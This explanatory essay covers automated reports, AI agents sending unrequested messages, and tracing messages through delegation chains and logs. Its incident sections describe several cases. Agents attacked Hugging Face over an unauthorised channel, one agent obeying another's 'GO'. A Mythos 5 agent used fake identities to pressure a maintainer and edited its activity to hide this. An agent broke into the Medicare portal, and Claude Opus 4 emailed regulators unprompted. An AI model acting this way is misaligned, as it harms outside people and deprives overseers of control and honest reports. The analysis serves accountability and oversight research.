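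Requiring a warrant therefore seems to place little burden on the police. A match will usually justify a warrant, as the Second Circuit acknowledged, and the search is rarely urgent. In *Lowers*, Google reported the files within three days of the upload, but the report went to the wrong county and sat there for about half a year. Lexipol's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* now advises officers that a match may support a warrant but doesn't replace one.

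In exchange, a judge can examine the basis of the report before anyone opens the file. This works only if the judge knows that the report came from a machine. The investigator in *Maher* opened the file before applying for a warrant to search the suspect's email accounts. She wrote that Google had reported an illegal image. Google had answered the reporting form accurately, but her summary left out that the report rested solely on a computer match.

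The same report from Google can currently have different legal effects in different states. An officer in New York or Virginia needs a warrant to open an unviewed file, while an officer in Texas or Florida does not if the match is exact. Wisconsin's highest court has held that Google's voluntary scanning is a private search (Courthouse News Service, *Wisconsin Supreme Court OKs warrantless searches of potential child porn*, 2026). In another Wisconsin case, about a Snapchat video, the defendant asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the case. The state urged the Court in June 2026 to refuse, partly because it considered the case a poor one for resolving the split among courts (Mealey's, *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute*, 2026).

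### A mark on the message and a rule for the receiver

Emergency services and courts have come to use two measures together. The first is a mark showing that a machine sent the message, such as eCall's activation field, the automated voice on a skier's phone or Google's "No" on the NCMEC form. The second is a rule that limits what such a message can trigger by itself. A phone's crash report leads to a callback, and a burglar alarm in Salt Lake City leads to a visit from a guard. In New York, a hash match lets an officer ask a judge for a warrant.

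Marking a message as unreviewed or as a test does little good without a rule for how to respond to it. In *Maher*, Google's form told the investigator that nobody had viewed the file, but the law at the time was unclear about what she should do. Strategic Air Command had a firm rule in June 1980, which was to treat every number on the screen as a possible attack, but the rule failed because nothing in the message distinguished a corrupted line test from a real warning.

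The agency that receives automated reports is usually the right party to set the rule for them, because it has to deal with false reports and knows what a mistaken response would do. But it relies on senders to mark their reports as automated, and an AI agent that contacts the police on its own initiative from its user's email account may not do so.

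## AI agents that send messages nobody asked for

An AI agent with an email account can write to anyone about anything, whereas an eCall unit can send only one kind of message, with every field listed in a published standard. The agent's owner gives it a goal and some tools, and the agent works out the steps, which may include sending a message the owner never imagined.

### How a task turns into a message

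*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes an agent as a large language model working in a loop. The model reads the latest information, keeps track of the task, picks a tool or next action, and reads the result. Suppose a drug company uses such an agent to handle its clinical trial records.

1. *Goal.* An employee asks for a summary of the safety data.
2. *Tools.* The company has connected the agent to its files and to email, so that it can send summaries to staff.
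3. *Observation.* The agent finds two files that disagree about how many patients fell ill.
4. *Choice.* The model can ignore the discrepancy, mention it in the summary, ask the employee, or write to somebody outside the company.
5. *Message.* If it chooses to write, the mail server delivers the email like any other.

On an automatic radar link, an engineer settled the fourth step beforehand by writing a rule, and could list and test every message the rule might produce. Nobody can do that for an agent with email. The company can list the agent's tools and perhaps restrict the recipients, but otherwise, by letting the agent use email, it in effect authorises in advance any message the agent might send that way.

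### Letters to the regulator

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a test much like this example. It described such conduct as "high-agency behavior" in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.

Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes an AI model working as an information assistant at a fictional pharmaceutical company. The model came across data that suggested fraud in a clinical trial and used its email tool to send a whistleblower letter to the Food and Drug Administration, with copies to the U.S. financial regulator and ProPublica, an investigative news outlet.

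Nobody had told the model to contact a regulator, but its instructions were very permissive. They told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* calls the prompts vague. They didn't specify what the model should do, but they made it fairly clear that it could depart from normal practice. The letter could hardly have surprised the testers who wrote the prompts, but a similar letter would probably surprise a company that had given its office assistant such instructions to make it more helpful.

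According to the system card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the users had to be doing something seriously wrong, and the model had to have command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative". It would then "frequently" take very bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* reports that earlier models behaved the same way, but less readily.

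Researchers have since built tests to measure how often agents send such messages. SnitchBench gives agents evidence of great harm and uses their email activity and transcripts to measure how often they contact government authorities or the media. A later test, WhistleBench, also counts unauthorised writing to files as reporting. It varies the task difficulty, moral framing, workflow instructions and tools.

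These differences make it hard to compare percentages. Under WhistleBench's definition, a model that leaves a warning in a file without permission has reported, even though it has not contacted anyone outside. The results also depend heavily on the instructions. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* notes that Anthropic's published results for its Fable 5 model show high refusal rates across the company's models on a mix of tasks that includes surveillance, but the paper's own experiments found that changes to the prompt could bring surveillance behaviour back. A reporting rate therefore describes a model with particular instructions and tools, and the same model may behave quite differently with others.

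Scenarios built around strong evidence of harm are also limited because they can show how readily a model reports guilty people, but not how often it would accuse innocent ones.

### Whether an agent should report wrongdoing

The best argument for letting agents report is that they may read records nobody else reads. Fraud in a drug trial can kill patients, and the agent that summarises every file may be the first to notice it. People running large frauds have also tended to need help from clerks and accountants, any of whom might report them. Replacing those employees with obedient software removes that risk.

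An agent could restore part of this check by refusing to help, without writing to anyone. But a refusal does nothing for patients who are already taking the drug.

The main worry about letting agents send unrequested messages is that they will make mistakes. A clerk who finds two conflicting tables can ask a colleague about them, but an agent may know only what the files contain. The files might be drafts, part of a training exercise or, as in Anthropic's case, part of a test.

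Even a very accurate agent could produce mostly false reports. In a hypothetical example, agents review a million sets of company records, of which 100 involve serious fraud. They report 90 of the frauds and wrongly report one in every thousand honest companies. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 1,090 reports are correct.

Supporters of letting agents report wrongdoing can answer that regulators would check the reports, much as emergency dispatchers call skiers back after an automatic crash alert. That works less well when the agent has copied in a journalist than when it has written confidentially to a regulator. A flood of weak reports would also slow the investigation of good ones.

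Somebody could also plant evidence. If a company's agent writes to regulators whenever it sees signs of fraud, a competitor could trigger a false report just by sending the agent convincing forged documents.

It is also unclear who would answer for a false accusation. Investigators can question a human whistleblower, and the risk of losing a job and a reputation discourages careless accusations. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, but its transcript may show exactly which files it read and in what order, which is more than most witnesses can offer. The transcript helps only if it survives and the accused company hands it over.

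A more modest arrangement would give the agent clear standing authorisation to report to a person the company has named in advance, such as a compliance officer, who would hold release authority for any outside report. The compliance officer may be part of the fraud, so a second recipient on the company's board would help. This seems a better choice for now than letting agents report straight to the authorities, which would be easier to defend if someone had measured how often agents accuse innocent people.

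### Seventy thousand messages and no warning

Agents can also fail to report serious wrongdoing by other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

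METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of that AI evaluation organisation and one from Redwood Research, describes an exchange among AI agents that should not have been communicating. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that was stuck left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a channel nobody had authorised.

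About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

The attack brought the agents no benefit. Most already had their flags, but they had read a paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They mainly hoped to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained. Hundreds of agents had acted on the same mistaken belief, and nobody on the channel knew the truth and could correct them.

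The agents built something like a chain of command. Coordinators handed out work, and other agents passed parts of it on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that began with a single coordinator. The agents also used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage one another.

In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and paused. Another agent, without authority from any person, then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

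Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

The agents rarely showed restraint, but it did sometimes work. One agent found email credentials on a computer the group had broken into. It considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the other agents for consent. A second agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

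No agent told a human about the attack. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach a human. A few raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

The search was imperfect because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. But the count would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

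Claude Opus 4 had an email tool and instructions to follow its conscience, while OpenAI's agents had a difficult task and, as one of them noted, no user to notify. This difference strengthens the case for an internal reporting channel, because a person might have stepped in before the attack if OpenAI's agents had been able to alert a supervisor or give up on an impossible task without penalty.

People at OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the channel. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents' messages. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

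An outage on 4 July led to a security investigation, and the repairs happened to erase the agents' messages. But the leaders did not know an improvised channel had existed, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody decided to send the 70,000 individual messages, but the company's own findings show how much people contributed to them. Training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of a task, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. People chose the training, the tasks and the reduced safeguards, and they can explain those choices.

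### Pressure on a real maintainer

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

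The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public cannot use the models in that form. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

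| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One run in five is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the 122 runs took place under very specific conditions and were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

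In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

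The maintainer refused. A single agent was behind all the people who seemed to agree. Their agreement could be persuasive, but it added no independent evidence, just as four batteries' copies of one radar track add none. The agent also sent other people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented harm, with little technical protection to back it up.

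According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain whether the agent understood that these people were real. An agent that believed it was in a simulation would have different motives from one that knowingly deceived a volunteer, but the maintainer would have received the same messages.

AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had given the agents internet access but had not permitted what they did with it, and it accepts that it failed to reconsider that access quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

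That explanation is fairly candid, but AISI was investigating itself. It plans an independent review with METR. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has already recorded 44 incidents involving large developers' agents, some of which escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users had not wanted.

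### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

Unlike the maintainer, who knew that something was wrong, an Australian government agency noticed nothing when an OpenAI agent got into its website in June 2026.

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way in and read aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

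The slow spread of the news is more troubling. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the following sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. Dates are in Australian Eastern time. The breach took place on 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
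| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | A review of old agent runs finds the breach | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | Nobody yet, because the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September | Staff check the inbox | The cybersecurity team at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | More of the agency's executives and the national signals intelligence agency |
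| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs ministerial advisers | The office of the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The minister's office tells colleagues | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI could have known about the intrusion in June from its records of the agent's actions, but it did not look for such behaviour until it began a retrospective review of billions of runs. Services Australia could also have known, because the intrusion took place on its own server. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that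 the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

OpenAI was therefore mainly responsible for reporting the breach, and it took about four weeks to do so after its team recorded it. The company told ITPro that it found the incident while looking for misaligned activity, and it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon later conceded to the inquiry that a warning with partial information would have been better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He was right, because Services Australia needed little more than the date and the website's address to start checking its server.

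The government then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Security staff used part of that time well, confirming the flaw and looking for further damage. But they rated the incident "low" in impact. That was reasonable if they considered only the data, but they did not account for a foreign company's software having broken into a government system without being instructed to.

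The minister's staff learned on 18 September that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents, and they worried that it might announce this one first. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Nobody suggested telling the AI Safety Institute until a day later. The minister's representative gave a practical reason for doing so: "as we will get asked when they were advised".

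The first public account was incomplete. In September, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. The reporting deadline would need to run from the first credible sign of a breach, because establishing all the facts could take months. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was still searching about 50 petabytes of records.

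## How a machine-sent message is traced to whoever authorised it

The receiver of an AI agent's message usually sees one sender, which may be only the last in a long chain of programs. Tracing the message means working back from that program to the person whose permission started the work. The receiver can do this before acting on the message if the permissions are signed, and an investigator can do it afterwards if the logs contain the right details.

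### Signatures and access tokens

A digital signature relies on two linked keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the message and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact message. The check fails if even a single digit changes in transit.

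Digital signatures make better evidence than codes based on a shared secret. If a radar and a missile battery share a secret key, the battery's crew can tell that a report came from the radar. But they can't prove this to an inquiry, because the battery's own computer could have produced the same code. If the radar instead signs its reports with a private key that it alone holds, no other machine can produce the signature unless someone has stolen the key.

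Under OAuth 2.0, the usual internet standard for access tokens (digital passes), an employee can let an agent read her calendar without giving it her password. Her company's server issues a token that sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and the agent shows the token to the calendar service.

Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. NIST (2026), the U.S. government's standards institute, finalised guidelines in September on how organisations can avoid exposing tokens to attackers. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe DPoP, a published standard that also makes the agent sign each request with its own private key, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it. They think this matters more for agents than for people, because agents' tokens tend to last longer and pass through more systems.

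None of this identifies an agent that shares its account with others. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of organisations in one survey used shared accounts for agents, 31 per cent let agents work under a human user's identity, and only 36 per cent gave agents their own identities. The figures overlap because many organisations do more than one of these.

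### One permission over four hops

In an invented example, Ana Ruiz, the safety manager of a factory, has to report a solvent spill to the river authority and asks agent A to do it. Agent A hands the job to agent B, which writes the report and asks agent C to send it. Agent C belongs to an outside delivery company. This is a delegation chain, in which a person's permission passes to one system and from it to others.

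| Hop | From | To | Permission or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruiz | Agent A | Report Tuesday's spill to any public authority, until Friday |
| 2 | Agent A | Agent B | Report the spill to the river authority, until Thursday evening |
| 3 | Agent B | Agent C | Send this exact report once, by 14:10 on Thursday |
| 4 | Agent C | River authority's reporting service | The report itself |

Each permission is narrower than the one above it, so no agent gains a power that Ruiz did not give. Engineers call this scope attenuation.

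The reporting service could simply trust agent C. If it wants to verify Ruiz's permission for itself, it needs all of these along with the report:

- Ruiz's original permission, with her signature, its limits, its expiry time and the name of agent A
- the permissions that A gave to B and B gave to C, each with the giver's signature and the recipient's name
- a reference in each permission to the one above it, so that nobody can attach a genuine permission to a different chain
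- agent C's fresh signature on the report, to prove that the sender is the agent named in the last permission
- the purpose of the request
- a way to look up whose keys these are and whether anyone has withdrawn a permission.

The service then works up the chain. Agent C's signature matches the key named in B's permission, and the report is the one B allowed. B's signature matches the key in A's permission, and A's matches the key in Ruiz's. No permission has expired, and none grants more than the one above it.

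The service has to check the whole chain, because a permission can have a genuine signature even if the signer had no right to give it. Suppose agent A had carelessly let B report until Sunday, and B had let C send the report on Saturday. All the signatures would be valid and C's permission would be in date, but Ruiz's permission would have expired on Friday. A service that checked only C's permission would accept the report.

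Finally, the service has to check that Ruiz may speak for the factory. The factory has to confirm this, for example through a register that the river authority trusts. Her signature can't prove it, just as a valid launch code can't prove to a missile crew that the president approved the order.

### What the log has to record

Suppose the report names the wrong chemical. The river authority asks the delivery company where the report came from, and the company looks up agent C's last request, number R4.

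| Field | Log that names only the last caller | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 14:02 | Thursday, 14:02 |
| Action | Sent a report to the river authority | Sent a report to the river authority |
| Agent | C | C |
| Principal (the person it acted for) | – | Ana Ruiz |
| Permission | – | Send this exact report once, by 14:10 |
| Purpose | – | Report Tuesday's spill |
| Parent request | – | R3, from agent B |

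An investigator with only the short log can trace the message no further than agent C. With the full log, the investigator can go from R3 to R2, in which agent A gave agent B the job, and then to R1, Ruiz's instruction. The full log also shows that agent B wrote the text, so that is where to look for the mistake.

A log of successful actions is not enough to audit an agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions, but it omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person approved the second version. Without those details, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or found a way round the rule.

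A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the factory requires a manager to approve any report that mentions an injury, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents obeyed. Recording more events wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove this formally, though they admit it is "not a deep result". Engineers therefore have to know the rules before they design the log, which rarely seems to happen.

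Investigators must also be able to trust the log. Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Level 1: the system only adds entries, and nobody can delete or reorder them.
- Level 2: each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: the system also signs the entries, so an outsider can check them without relying on the system itself.

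Level 2 is weaker if one organisation controls the whole log, because it could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. Someone outside the organisation has to hold a copy of the latest hash, or the log needs signatures. Agents should not be able to edit the log, since an agent may try to hide what it did, as one did in the AISI incident.

Good logging seems to add little delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That might matter to a stock trader, but it doesn't justify leaving such records out of an email system.

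### Attribution completeness

Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose full chain an investigator can recover. Nian and colleagues also measure the average length of the recovered chains. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 messages that each travelled four hops.

| Hops that the investigator can recover | Messages |
|---|---|
| All 4 | 810 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 |

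Attribution completeness is 81 per cent (810 of 1,000 messages). The average recovered length is 3.67 of 4 hops, or 92 per cent. A company that published only the second figure would look good, even though it couldn't name the person behind 190 of the messages.

The 81 per cent covers only logged messages. If the agents had also sent 200 unlogged messages, the true share would be 810 out of 1,200, or about two thirds. The measure also counts every action equally. A company could score 99 per cent because it can trace all its routine file searches, and still be unable to trace any message its agents sent to the police.

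Small losses at each hop add up. If each hop keeps its link to the previous one 95 per cent of the time, and the losses are unrelated, the chance of recovering a four-hop chain is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

| Links kept at each hop | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |

Real losses probably cluster, so completeness can be higher or far lower than the table suggests. If the same 5 per cent of tasks lose all their links, completeness stays at 95 per cent however long the chain is. But if the delivery company in the example never stores the parent request, nobody can use its records to trace any message that passes through it, however carefully the factory keeps its own.

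### What nobody can yet prove

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found that OAuth handles one hop well. But no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised a particular agent's action at the third or fourth hop. Engineers know how to build what Ruiz's four-hop example describes, but no production-ready standard provides it yet.

No widely used token format carries the whole signed chain. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so they can't compare permissions automatically. Software can easily check that Thursday comes before Friday, but checking whether permission to "deal with the spill" covers a call to a journalist is much harder.

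Issuing a new token at every hop helps only partly. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They prefer permissions with conditions that software checks at the time of use, such as "valid only on secure hardware". They support this with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic models, which fall short of a working system in several companies.

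Matching logs across organisations is probably harder still, since it takes agreement as well as engineering. In the spill example, the factory, the delivery company and the river authority each hold part of the record. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that would make such logs consistent or even compatible in format. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems whose members have agreed on common rules, and open environments such as the public internet. A single organisation can order all its teams to use one log format, but nobody can do that on the open internet, where the Medicare case happened. In that case, OpenAI held the agent's records and an Australian agency ran the server.

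Besanson's *SARC* (2026) proposes records that branch like a tree, so that actions can still be attributed when one agent splits a task among several others. It would also limit an agent that works for several principals to actions that every principal has the authority to allow. Besanson evaluated the proposal on a simulated purchasing task and states that the results don't estimate performance in real use.

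A tree still assumes that somebody assigned the work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed jobs to one another on a channel that nobody had authorised, so investigators would have found no permission behind a particular job. In such cases, Nian and colleagues suggest that investigators recover the network of interactions, instead of a single chain, that led to the outcome.

Even a complete chain can hide the real source of a message. Suppose agent B reads an email about the spill that contains a hidden instruction to understate the amount. This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads takes over its task. B's permission from Ruiz would still be valid, and so would every signature. The trace would lead to Ruiz and miss the person who wrote the email. Surapani and colleagues therefore want systems to track where content came from as well as who passed authority to whom,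 and to check both before an agent acts.

### Finished standards and drafts

NIST has been working on agent identity since early 2026. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It was released for public comment and drew more than 600 responses.

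The responses helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth and colleagues published on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and there should be a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. This is close to what the spill example needs. But the principles were published in a blog post, and NIST acknowledges that today's standards don't fully meet all of them. A detailed practice guide is still to come.

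The other main drafting body is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The table shows where the IETF and protocol documents stood in April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

| Document | Status | What it offers for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Published IETF standard | Permission over one hop |
| DPoP | Published IETF standard | Ties a token to the holder of a key |
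| SPIFFE | In production use | Identifies the running program, but not what it may do |
| Model Context Protocol | In wide use | Connects agents to tools, with no link from a tool call to the consent behind it |
| Agent2Agent | Published protocol | Lets agents find each other through descriptions that their own operators write |
| NIST token guidelines | Final guidance, September 2026 | Protects tokens from theft and misuse |
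| AIMS | Individual draft at the IETF | Credentials that name both the agent and its owner |
| NIST concept paper | Draft for comment, February 2026 | Proposes a demonstration project |
| NIST design principles | Blog post, October 2026 | Sets goals for later work |

The finished documents mostly cover how to identify the program that is calling, while the harder question of whose permission it has is dealt with in drafts. AIMS is the most ambitious attempt to cover both, but in April its security section still read "TODO Security". A company whose agents follow the relevant standards may therefore still be unable to trace a message past the first hop.

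### Where the 28 per cent figure comes from

Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) claims that only 28 per cent of organisations can trace agents' actions to a "human sponsor" across all their environments. Strata sells identity software, so it benefits if customers find that number alarming.

The figure comes from a survey that Strata commissioned and paid for. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, conducted the survey and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. According to the alliance's press release (2026), Strata also helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

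The result is worded differently in the press release, according to which 28 per cent could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system". That figure would include organisations that can trace an action only to another program. The share that can trace one to a person is therefore probably lower than 28 per cent, and Strata's version makes the result sound better than it was.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that a further 46 per cent of respondents could trace actions in some environments, 9 per cent could not do so at all, and 16 per cent were unsure. About three quarters could therefore trace at least some actions, which is less dramatic than the headline suggests.

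These are respondents' opinions of their own systems, and nobody tested them. The alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 40 per cent of the organisations had agents in production, so some answers may have described pilots or plans. A later survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 68 per cent of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. According to ITPro, another company, Aembit, commissioned that survey. The two surveys' results are consistent, and it would be surprising if most organisations were good at this, but the 28 per cent figure is only a rough indication.

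### How financial markets name the algorithm

Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to report which person or algorithm decided on each trade, and which carried it out. Firms identify people by an identification number and algorithms by a code, which they must use consistently and never reuse for another algorithm. If several people made the decision together, the firm must determine which of them was primarily responsible.

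A firm that trades by algorithm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order. And it must have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

An organisation could apply both ideas to AI agents. It could give each agent a lasting code and name one person for each permission. It could also make every permission depend on its parent permission. Withdrawing Ruiz's permission would then stop agents A, B and C together, as long as receivers check for withdrawals.

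The comparison is limited because markets are easier to supervise. Licensed firms send orders in fixed formats to known venues, while an agent can send free text to anyone. The EU reports can reach regulators as late as the next working day, so they help explain a bad trade but can't prevent it. A kill function cancels only orders that nobody has accepted yet.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending trading orders that nobody wanted. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

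Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The fault had developed over nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. They didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check.
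4. On 1 August, customers' orders with that switch set reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, it didn't stop when an order was full.

The router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of others.

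From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems generated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. It also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. While the router kept sending orders, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there as well. If they had been better able to trace the orders, they might have switched off one server instead.

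NORAD's repairs of 1980 included software that compared outgoing warnings with the data behind them. The SEC noted that Knight had no similar check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Like NORAD, Knight had also had an accident involving test data. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the exact problem each time.

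A full delegation chain would not have prevented the loss. Every unwanted order came from a genuine customer order, so a trace would have led to customers who had done nothing wrong. The router had no limit on the total it could send. Surapani and colleagues list such limits, which they call aggregation bounds, among the main unsolved problems for AI agents. The instruction "report the spill" sets no such limit, unlike "send this exact report once".

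The SEC censured Knight, made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and fined it $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the firm had already lost.

### What a signature leaves open

Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the SEC requires of brokers. It should have stated that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but because of a drafting error that the chief executive didn't notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error, and all nine people believed that Knight was in compliance. Tracing the approval would have led to these nine people, none of whom understood the state of the controls.

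A trace of an AI agent's message has the same limit. It can prove that Ruiz permitted agent A to report the spill, but not that she realised A could involve an outside company or knew what else A might write.

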